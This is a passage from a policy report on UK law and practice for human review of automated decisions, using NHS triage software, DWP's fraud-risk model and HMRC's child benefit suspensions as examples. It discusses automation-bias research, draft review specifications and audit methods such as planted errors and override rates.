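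A human check can also fail to solve the problem when the fault is in the rule being applied. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered the case of four working mothers whose employers sometimes paid them a few days early because payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday. Universal Credit then counted two months' wages in one monthly assessment and none in the next, so their payments varied widely from month to month. The court held that it was irrational for DWP not to fix this. An official who reviewed one of these awards would have found that the computer had applied the regulations correctly, so the women needed a change to the rule.

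The equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 also concerns the system as a whole. It requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In the *Bridges* case, also in 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept that this was enough.

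The same reasoning applies to the DWP and the NHS, so a GP's approval of each triage result can't replace a test for bias. Anyone affected can seek judicial review, but a successful claim usually leads the public body to reconsider its system and doesn't give the claimant a personal right to a human decision.

### The government's own guidance

The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, sets ten principles for departments. The fourth is to have meaningful human control at the right stages. For products that have to respond immediately, such as chatbots, the playbook calls for thorough testing and regular checks, because a person can't approve each answer first.

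An NHS triage tool that replies within seconds could fit this description, although a wrong answer from it may do far more harm than one from a chatbot about passport renewals. The playbook leaves that judgement to the department.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what public bodies should publish about an algorithmic tool: what it does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Government policy requires central government departments to follow it, but no statute does. DWP's record for the advances model follows the standard, but DWP could still withhold how many people the model flags. Neither the standard nor the record gives a claimant anything to enforce directly.

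### Scotland and Northern Ireland

DWP runs Universal Credit in Scotland, so it works the same way there as in England and Wales. But the Scottish Government's agency, Social Security Scotland, now pays disability benefits and several others under separate Scottish law. Its internal review is called a redetermination. Unlike DWP, the agency has a deadline, which is 56 days for the main disability benefits. If it misses the deadline, the claimant can go straight to the tribunal. The same rule would be a simple improvement to mandatory reconsideration, and it would help people refused by a human official as much as those refused by software.

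In Northern Ireland, the Department for Communities runs Universal Credit under separate legislation with a matching rule on decisions by computer. Claimants there also go through reconsideration before an appeal. The equality duty comes from section 75 of the Northern Ireland Act 1998 instead of the Equality Act, so a rule drafted for the whole UK has to refer to both Acts.

### When triage software is a medical device

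In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating illness. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the rules on medical devices, and looks at the maker's instructions, labels and advertising to determine that purpose. A program that only offers Alex a list of free appointments has no medical purpose, but one that uses his answers to decide that his cough can wait a week probably does.

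It is less clear whether a program that only summarises Alex's answers for the GP counts as a medical device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports recent MHRA guidance on ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and writes notes. These products are not regulated as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. By analogy, the program summarising Alex's answers might not be regulated either, even though a summary that omits his weight loss could mislead the GP as badly as a wrong urgency rating.

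Medical devices fall into four risk classes, from Class I (the lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. British law still follows an older EU directive, under which software that allows "direct diagnosis" is usually Class IIa or higher, and much other software is Class I by default. Under European guidance on the directive, a diagnosis is direct if the device makes it alone or provides the decisive information. A supplier can therefore argue for Class I on the grounds that its product only supports a clinician. That argument becomes much weaker if a practice stops having a clinician review the results.

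For a standard Class I product, the company assesses its own evidence, declares that the product meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA. From Class IIa upwards, an independent approved body must examine the company's work before sale. Safety law still requires makers of self-declared software to hold clinical evidence and report serious incidents. But a practice that reads "registered with the MHRA" in a brochure may wrongly assume that someone outside the company has checked how often the software misses an emergency.

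A product can also change in ways that move it into a higher class. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* looked at how new functions, integration with other systems and real-world use can change a device's classification. It came from a programme in which the MHRA tests regulatory problems with companies. One of its examples was TORTUS, a voice tool based on a large language model and self-declared as Class I. Regulators face a similar question with Smart Triage, because each practice can change its routing rules.

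Northern Ireland follows the EU's newer medical device regulation, which normally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in Class IIa or higher. The same triage tool may therefore need an independent assessment to be used in Belfast but not in Birmingham. Some suppliers will already have one because they also sell in the EU.

Device law doesn't directly require a clinician to see every case, whatever the device's class. It can do so indirectly, when the manufacturer specifies in the instructions that a clinician must review the results. A practice that skips this review is using the device outside its intended purpose.

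### Safety standards, contracts and professional duties

Two clinical safety standards apply to health software in the NHS in England, DCB0129 for the organisations that make it and DCB0160 for those that deploy it. Each organisation must appoint a registered clinician with suitable training as its clinical safety officer. It must also identify and record hazards, and explain in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable.

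One hazard would be a triage tool telling someone with appendicitis to see a pharmacist. The organisation could respond by having a clinician read every self-care result, making the software more cautious about abdominal pain, or telling patients when to seek help again. The standards don't specify which. But if the safety case relies on a clinician's check, the practice can't drop the check to save time without reassessing the risk.

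The standard GP contract in England requires a practice to respond appropriately when a patient gets in touch, for example with an appointment, advice or a referral to another service. It doesn't require a clinician to write the response. A local NHS commissioner or a practice could ask for more in a contract for triage software.

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, says they remain responsible for the decisions they make with AI. A GP who approves a triage result without reading the patient's answers can't defend herself by saying that the software's result looked certain. Nurses have similar duties under their own code, but the receptionist who sorts online forms has no professional regulator. These duties apply when a professional takes part in a case, but they don't require one to take part. If the app sends Alex to a pharmacy and nobody at the practice sees his answers,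 no individual clinician has made that decision, although the people who chose and set up the system may have to answer for it.

Patients have no general right to opt out of AI in their direct care, although most people in the King's College London survey wanted one for triage. The national data opt-out applies to the use of confidential patient information for research and planning, not to direct care. A patient can refuse a treatment, ask for a particular doctor or change practice, but none of these obliges a practice to sort the patient's requests without AI.

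### What the National Commission recommended

Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that 761 people and organisations responded to a call for evidence from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025. In every group, from patients to industry, between 77% and 88% thought the legal framework on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, but it is unusual for patients and suppliers to share a complaint.

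The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to HTN, its main argument is that the present system suits products that stay the same after approval, whereas AI products can change quickly and perform differently from place to place. It also criticised the self-declared Class I route, saying that so many AI products use it that their risks and benefits are poorly understood, and that some may need more scrutiny before deployment.

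The commission proposed staged authorisation for new AI models, which *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares to L-plates for learner drivers. A model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as it proved safe in practice. According to HTN, the first users would be healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI.

Staged authorisation would suit triage well. A clinician could approve every result in the first practices to use the tool, and the regulator could later allow it to release some types of result without that approval if the evidence supported it. This application to triage is my own, as the Commission's announcement mentions "tight guardrails" without specifying who would check what.

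The Commission also wanted devices to be monitored for as long as they are in use. Manufacturers would report worsening performance and new risks, the public could search for safety information on a device, and the MHRA would be able to fine companies that broke the law. The Commission recommended improving the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and devices. According to Browne Jacobson, many clinicians don't know that the scheme already covers AI devices.

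The Commission proposed that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators should each have defined duties. Contracts would set out which risks the supplier controls and which the provider controls, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, particularly welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people work with a device in practice. Such advice could help the tired GP more than another reminder to be careful.

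*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the usual model of AI advice may reduce a clinician to a "sense check" while leaving her legally accountable for the result. She would then be a "liability sink", blamed for a recommendation she could neither fully understand nor control. The GP who has three minutes for each request and sees only the AI's summary is in roughly this position.

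Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, agreed with the Commission that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on product liability law. Medical Protection has an obvious interest in moving liability from doctors to developers, but its complaint is fair, because a contract between a practice and a supplier doesn't settle what an injured patient can claim from either.

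In England, a state scheme run by NHS Resolution pays for most negligence claims arising from GPs' NHS work, so a GP is unlikely to pay the compensation herself. She may still face a complaint and a disciplinary investigation, and have to live with having signed off the mistake. NHS Resolution published guidance on AI and liability alongside the Commission's report.

This conflicts with what patients want. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, reports that respondents to the call for evidence did not want accountability to rest with one person, but that health professionals wanted to keep clinical accountability. A rule that makes a clinician approve everything gives patients a named person to hold responsible, but it mainly shifts blame to that clinician unless it also gives her enough time, information and authority to disagree with the software.

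The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Accepting them does not by itself change the law. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first steps: draft guidance by December 2026 on devices that change over time, a consultation on classification in 2027 and a full timetable by spring 2027. The government has committed only to "exploring" staged authorisation.

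The next phase of AI Airlock will test how to monitor devices after deployment, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, also reports a commitment to improve routes to redress when care falls short. But the consultation on classification is still to come, so NHS England could meet its April 2028 target for the triage tool before the new rules are in force.

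Neither the Commission's announcement nor HTN's longer account includes a recommendation that a clinician see every case. The Commission heard that the public wanted meaningful human oversight, and it responded mostly by recommending supervision of products and organisations.

### Where a requirement for a human can go

Policymakers can require a person to check AI results in several ways. A contract is the quickest way to require a check before every result takes effect, but Alex couldn't enforce a contract between his practice and a supplier. The claimant can enforce her right to appeal, but only after the refusal. A new statutory duty could require review before a result takes effect and give the affected person a remedy if it didn't happen. No current rule for triage or Universal Credit does both for every case.

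| Form | Example | Who can enforce it | When the human acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty | Data protection safeguards; the equality duty | The Information Commission for data protection; the courts for both | On request after a solely automated decision; for equality, when designing and monitoring the system |
| Product condition | Instructions that a clinician must review each triage result | The MHRA against the maker; the health regulator or commissioner against a practice that ignores the condition | Before the result takes effect, in every case the instructions cover |
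| Professional duty | A doctor's responsibility for decisions made with AI | The General Medical Council, or the regulator of the profession concerned | Whenever a professional takes part, but not if the software acts alone |
| Guidance | The *AI Playbook*; the transparency standard | Nobody directly, though a court may ask why a body ignored its own policy | At the stages the public body chooses |
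| Contract | An NHS contract that requires clinical approval of self-care results | The parties to the contract, usually a commissioner, practice or supplier | Whenever the contract specifies, including before every result |
| Appeal right | Mandatory reconsideration and the tribunal | The claimant, with a tribunal decision that binds DWP | After the decision, if the claimant asks |

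## How to specify a human review and test that it works

If a contract requires only that a human review the result, a GP could comply by reading the patient's record before replying, or by clearing forty results between appointments. Whoever drafts the rule has to make eight choices, and each can go wrong in a way an auditor can check for.

| Choice | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
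| Which results trigger a review | The software treats its own mistakes as safe, so nobody sees them | Staff find errors in a random sample of results that skipped review |
| Whether review comes before or after the result takes effect | The patient has gone home, or the rent is overdue, before the reviewer acts | Logs show reviews ending after the patient acted or the money stopped |
| Who reviews | The reviewer lacks the training to spot a mistake | Experienced staff decide the same cases differently |
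| What the reviewer sees | An AI summary leaves out the crucial fact | Reviewers miss test errors that only the original answers reveal |
| Power to depart from the AI | Disagreeing needs a manager's approval or a long explanation | Reviewers disagree with the AI in blind tests but rarely in live cases |
| Time allowed | A backlog pushes reviewers to approve faster | Reviews get shorter and missed errors rise as the queue grows |
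| What the person is told | A claimant doesn't know what to dispute | Decisive evidence first appears at the tribunal |
| What staff record | The log shows only that someone clicked "approve" | Nobody can tell what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer |

The choices depend on one another. For example, a reviewer who has two minutes to approve a result can make little use of a full medical record.

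### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Some critics doubt that careful drafting can make these rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to overrule the software, and some require human input to be "meaningful". All of them depend on people recognising an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that the evidence suggests people mostly can't.

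If that is right, the check makes the software easier to adopt without removing the harm. A minister or supplier can answer any complaint by pointing to the human reviewer, who then gets the blame when something goes wrong. A useless check could therefore be worse than none, because without it someone would have to defend the software on its merits.

DWP has used human involvement as reassurance in this way. Its 2022–23 annual report, as quoted in a freedom of information request that the ICO answered in August 2023, cited the ICO's finding of "sufficient and meaningful human involvement" in the processes it had examined. The ICO also found no evidence of undue harm, so the quotation does not show that DWP's algorithms are faulty. But the presence of a person does not show how many mistakes that person catches.

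Green proposes that a public body should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public approves the algorithm's use.

Green's argument is weakest in comparing a flawed review with no review. A review that catches 60% of mistakes is badly flawed, but it still helps the patients who would have been affected by the mistakes it catches. UK law also now allows many automated decisions without prior review, so removing a weak check would not necessarily force anyone to defend the software. Some people also want a human to hear their case, and even a reviewer who is poor at finding errors can do that. Green's demand for evidence still holds, because nobody knows whether a review catches 60% of mistakes or 5% until someone measures it.

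### What the experiments found

Recent experiments partly support Green. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, once alone and once with AI advice, sometimes under time pressure. The advice improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them into an error they probably wouldn't have made alone. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, although there may have been too few to detect a change. It did appear to make them more serious, because experts in a hurry followed the wrong advice more closely.

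Hiding unreliable AI advice makes reviewers more accurate than showing it, but can also lead them to miss more problems than they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated hospital patients on paper. Their accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw wrong AI answers. When the software withheld its unreliable answers and displayed a notice saying so, accuracy recovered to 64%. But compared with having no AI, missed diagnoses rose by 18% and missed treatments by 35%. Perhaps the clinicians took the absence of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong. A triage reviewer who knows that the software flags dangerous cases could likewise check the rest less carefully.

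Explanations of AI predictions have done little to protect reviewers from the models' errors, though they are a popular remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 clinicians saw predictions from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. The biased predictions cut diagnostic accuracy from a baseline of 73% by 11 percentage points, and by nine points when clinicians also saw pictures showing what the model had relied on.

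The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Labelling data is very different from triage, but a GP who can agree with the software in one click and must write a paragraph to overrule it faces the same temptation to accept its suggestion.

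*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. That should be encouraging for using clinicians as reviewers, at least if they have time, because a GP with three hundred results to clear before going home has some of the same incentives as the online workers.

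Doctors also tend to do better with AI than without it. *AI Consilium* reports a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care in written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who couldn't, and took about two minutes longer per case. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis both when it gave the first opinion and when it gave the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI working alone in either trial.

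This last comparison is the relevant one for a review rule, because the rule adds a doctor to the AI. The trials give clearer evidence that AI improves doctors' decisions than that doctors improve the AI's, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so a reviewer has less to correct. But the doctors and the AI in these trials worked from the same written case. A reviewer who can ring the patient, or look up a claimant's payslips, has evidence that the software lacks. Results from two UK benefit programmes suggest that this extra evidence makes a large difference.

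### DWP's fraud-risk models

DWP's employees never see the advances model's score for a request that it flags, so they can't defer to it. This guards against automation bias better than an explanation would. DWP entered "N/A" under required training in its transparency record. That may mean only that staff need no training in a tool they never see, but DWP does not describe in the record how they learn to judge a request.

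DWP found that the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraudulent advances in 2024–25 as a random control sample. This ratio does not show what share of the flagged requests were fraudulent. If staff refuse 1% of requests in the control sample, they refuse about 3% of those the model flags, and 97 in every 100 flagged claimants wait for a review that does not lead to a refusal. If staff refuse 20% of the control sample, they refuse 58% of flagged requests, and the model looks far more useful.

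The description of the control sample is also confusing. DWP says it combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that it sampled the same proportion of each group. It can't mean that each group made up half of the sample, because then neither group could have more than twice the sample's average rate. For a newer estimate, the place to start is the effectiveness assessment that accompanied DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which MPs published in September.

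DWP does have a hit rate for a different programme, Targeted Case Review, in which staff and contractors check existing Universal Credit claims. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they checked in 2024–25. DWP had expected 24%, which was also the rate in a random sample for its annual statistics. That sample counted errors as small as 10p, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

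The fairness findings for the advances model are more detailed. In this table, 1 means a group had the same chance as its comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance of refusal once referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
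| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and staff then refused a much smaller share of them. The older group was therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to have a request held up and then approved. (For people aged 66 and over, the referral figure was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

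The result for non-UK nationals is debatable. Staff refused about the same share of flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals, so a flag was equally reliable for both groups, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to wait for a review that ended in approval. DWP also counts a referral as correct if an employee refused the advance, so if staff were harsher on foreign claimants, the model would look accurate where it shared their bias. It could have learned that bias from the past decisions on advances used to train it.

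DWP said it would retrain the model and concluded that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, has since closed its inquiry. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that it was satisfied, based on classified evidence, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. Even without nationality as an input, other details of a claim can correlate with it strongly enough to produce a disparity like the one DWP measured.

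The National Audit Office reported in October 2025 that DWP was developing and testing four more models. Three targeted the main kinds of fraud loss in Universal Credit, and the fourth would support reviews of existing claims. Big Brother Watch, which obtained internal documents, says DWP's analyses also found disparities in pilot tools.

The savings so far are small. DWP's most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield (2025), told MPs that the 7,000 or so refusals over three years had directly saved less than £5 million. He added that DWP could not give precise statistics on advances fraud because it had no formal programme of random enquiries. This is odd, because DWP already sends random low-risk requests to staff. The sample may be too small to measure fraud, or a quick review may miss too much of it. Without those statistics, DWP can't say how much fraud the model and its reviewers let through.

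### HMRC's child benefit suspensions

DWP's staff look at a request before they refuse it. In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) stopped people's money and then asked questions.

The pilot a year earlier had gone well. The Home Office matched child benefit records with airline data to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then searched payroll records for signs that these people were still working in the UK, and removed 12% of the matches before anyone contacted a family. Staff suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and found 61% of them ineligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

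HMRC meant to use experienced staff for the full rollout too, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. Employees made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, and staff did make each suspension and final decision. But those staff no longer had the check most likely to contradict the travel data, which had serious gaps. The data included people who had booked a flight and cancelled the trip. It covered only flights, so people who flew out and came home by ferry could appear to have emigrated, as could people from Northern Ireland who returned through Dublin and over the land border. The search had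 also widened from the past 12 months to the past five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some enquiries concerned children who were born after their parent's supposed absence.

Families then had to prove that they lived in the UK. Those who had flown to countries in the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a letter that HMRC had not tested, with more than 70 questions across 14 pages.

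Phone calls eventually alerted HMRC to the problem in mid-October. Complaints about child benefit did not rise, so a department that relied on complaints would have missed it. HMRC trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, and by mid-November this had restored 5,327 payments, more than a fifth of those HMRC had stopped.

HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave MPs nearly final figures in September. Of about 23,700 closed cases, 14,400 families were entitled to the money and 9,300 were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants were entitled. The ineligible total may be too high, because HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been entitled.

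The case supports Green's warning that a human decision can be a formality, since staff stopped payments to three entitled families for every two that were not entitled. However, the human payroll search in the pilot worked, because people with the right experience looked at evidence that was missing from the travel data.

HMRC restarted the rollout in March 2026. Staff now check payroll records first, and families have at least a month to reply before any suspension. By late July, almost half of about 650 closed cases had turned out to be ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. It is too early to compare the two rollouts, because HMRC cleared entitled families sooner in the first one, so the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in November to 41% by February.

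### Reviewing 10,000 triage results

In this invented example, a triage tool produces 10,000 results, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers spend two minutes on each result they check and catch 60% of the errors in those results. The practice can have them check every result or only the 20% that a risk rule flags, which contain 70% of the errors.

| | Check everything | Check the flagged fifth |
|---|---|---|
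| Results reviewed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Clinicians' time | 333 hours | 67 hours |
| Errors among the reviewed results | 200 | 140 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 84 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 116 |

Checking every decision instead of only the flagged fifth catches 36 more errors but takes 267 more hours, or about seven and a half hours per extra error. Within the flagged fifth, reviewers find an error every 48 minutes. Seven hours of a clinician's time may well be justified to catch a missed heart attack, but not to catch a sore throat that was marked as more urgent than it was.

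The 60% catch rate is unlikely to be the same under both plans. A reviewer who checks everything sees one error in every 50 results, and attention drifts when errors are that rare. If the catch rate fell to 42%, checking everything would catch no more errors than checking only the flagged fifth at 60%. The practice could also use all 333 hours to check the flagged results, at ten minutes each. If the extra time raised the catch rate to 86%, this would catch as many errors as checking everything at 60%.

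Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly changed 1% of the correct results they saw, checking everything would add 98 errors, for a total of 178, while checking only the fifth would add about 19, for a total of 135. Many of the added errors would do little damage, such as giving someone an earlier appointment than they needed, but some would send a sick patient to the back of the queue.

Then there is the wait. Let *h* be the average harm from a missed error and *d* the average harm from holding back a result until someone has reviewed it. Leaving aside the reviewers' own mistakes, the total harm is

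$$80h+10{,}000d\ \text{ for everything,}\qquad 116h+2{,}000d\ \text{ for the flagged fifth}$$

The two are equal when *d* is *h*/222, that is, when holding back 222 results does as much harm as one missed error. The practice then gains nothing from checking the other 8,000. A ten-minute wait probably does far less harm than that, but an overnight wait could do more, because a few of those patients will be seriously ill.

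A practice can avoid much of this harm by sending urgent results straight out and holding back only the reassuring ones.

### A specification for triage

The draft below follows that approach. The numbers in it are starting points for a practice to test.

1. The software releases emergency and same-day results immediately. A clinician reviews every result that suggests self-care or a pharmacy before the patient receives it, along with any other result that separate risk rules pick out, such as a cough that has lasted more than three weeks.
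2. A clinician also reviews a random 2% of all other results by the end of the working day.
3. The reviewer is qualified to triage the same patients without AI.
4. The reviewer sees the patient's own answers and relevant medical record, and enters an urgency level before the software's rating appears.
5. The reviewer can choose any level or ring the patient. Disagreeing with the software takes no more steps than agreeing and needs nobody's permission.
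6. The practice releases reviewed results within two hours during opening hours. An overdue result becomes a same-day request, and a result that arrives overnight goes to the front of the morning queue. Patients who are waiting see advice on when to seek urgent help.
7. The message says that software assessed the request, whether a clinician reviewed it, what the main reasons were and how to reach a clinician that day.
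8. The practice records the reviewer's first rating, the software's rating, the final result, the time spent and any emergency care the patient needed within 14 days.

Clause 4 takes the most time because the reviewer must do the triage rather than just approve it. It is also the best protection against reviewers approving the AI's rating after only a glance. It doesn't remove automation bias, because a clinician may still abandon a correct rating after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The record in clause 8 would show how often this happens.

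At the partnership Painter and colleagues studied, the self-care results would have numbered about 1,280 in every 10,000, not counting any added by the risk rules. The results that go straight out may still count as solely automated decisions that use health data, so the NHS body would need legal grounds for them and must offer the safeguards.

### A specification for benefit refusals

A rule for benefits has to cover data matching as well as AI, and suspensions as well as refusals.

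1. The rule applies whenever the output of a model or a data match could lead DWP to refuse, reduce or suspend a payment.
2. An official reviews the case before that happens. For a benefit already in payment, the claimant has a month to reply, and the money continues meanwhile unless the official records specific evidence of identity fraud.
3. The official has training in deciding that benefit. A different official handles any reconsideration.
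4. The official sees the claim, the evidence behind the match and any records that might support the claimant, such as payroll data, but no risk score.
5. The official can pay in full without a manager's approval, and managers set no targets for refusals.
6. Officials decide on an advance by the end of the next working day. A manager takes over overdue cases that day.
7. The letter states the disputed fact and where it came from, and gives a number that the claimant can ring to answer it.
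8. DWP records the evidence that the official examined, the reason for the decision, the dates on which money stopped and restarted, and the result of any reconsideration or appeal.

The usual objection to clause 2 is that it pays ineligible people for another month. In the child benefit case, an extra month for all 9,300 ineligible families would cost about £1.1 million at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, or somewhat more with younger siblings. That is about 2% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved, before costs, from the first rollout. Waiting for a reply would have spared many of the 14,400 entitled families a suspension. The comparison would be less favourable for a larger benefit or an organised fraud, which is why there is an exception.

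The dates in clause 8 matter because HMRC could not tell the auditors how long entitled families had waited, on average, to get their payments back.

### Planted errors, blind decisions and override rates

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of results that reviewers change. Officials may present a low rate as proof that the software is accurate, and critics may take the same rate as proof of rubber-stamping. Neither can know from the rate alone:

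$$\text{override rate}=ec+(1-e)f$$

Here *e* is the share of results that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct results that they wrongly change. Suppose that *f* is zero in two services. In the first, the software gets 2% of results wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so they override 1.2% of results. In the second, the software gets 12% wrong and reviewers catch 10% of the errors, so they also override 1.2%. Although the override rates are the same, reviewers miss 80 errors in every 10,000 results in the first service and 1,080 in the second.

 

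Planted errors measure *c* directly. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. A practice could add invented patients to the review queue, including one with a worsening cough whom the software has supposedly sent to a pharmacy, and count how many its clinicians catch. DWP could plant a case in which the supposed partner is the claimant's brother, or the £18,000 in her account belongs to her mother. Planted cases with correct results measure *f*. Staff should know about the tests but not which cases are fake, and no planted case should take a real patient's appointment.

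If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error on the catch rate is about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether the review works, but not to rank individual clinicians. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch every absurd mistake may miss subtle ones.

In a blind second decision, another qualified person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's answer. A third person settles disagreements, since two competent GPs can reach different decisions on the same case. This gives an estimate of *e*. The sample must include results that skipped review. In the worked example, 60 of the 8,000 unflagged results were wrong, or 0.75%. A practice that sampled 400 unflagged results and found no errors could not rule out a rate that high. For benefits, the second official should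 decide from the full evidence, and the sample should include refusals that nobody challenged.

Comparing outcomes across groups can reveal a fault that no single reviewer would notice. In triage, the practice would compare how often patients with reassuring results needed emergency care soon afterwards, by age, sex, ethnicity, disability and first language. In benefits, DWP would compare referrals, refusals, waiting times and successful challenges. In the child benefit case, 90% of suspended claimants in Northern Ireland were entitled to their money, compared with about 60% elsewhere. Departments often lack the data for such comparisons. DWP could analyse only age, one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because too few of the claimants whom the model flagged had answered the department's equality questions.

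These tests should begin before launch, as Green's argument implies, and run again whenever the software, the staffing or the workload changes. HMRC's pilot was a good test, but HMRC then changed the process it had tested. The rule should also set in advance what happens after a bad result. For example, if clinicians catch fewer than half of the planted errors, the practice could halve the number of reviews per hour and test again. If they still catch fewer than half, it could stop using the tool for self-care results.
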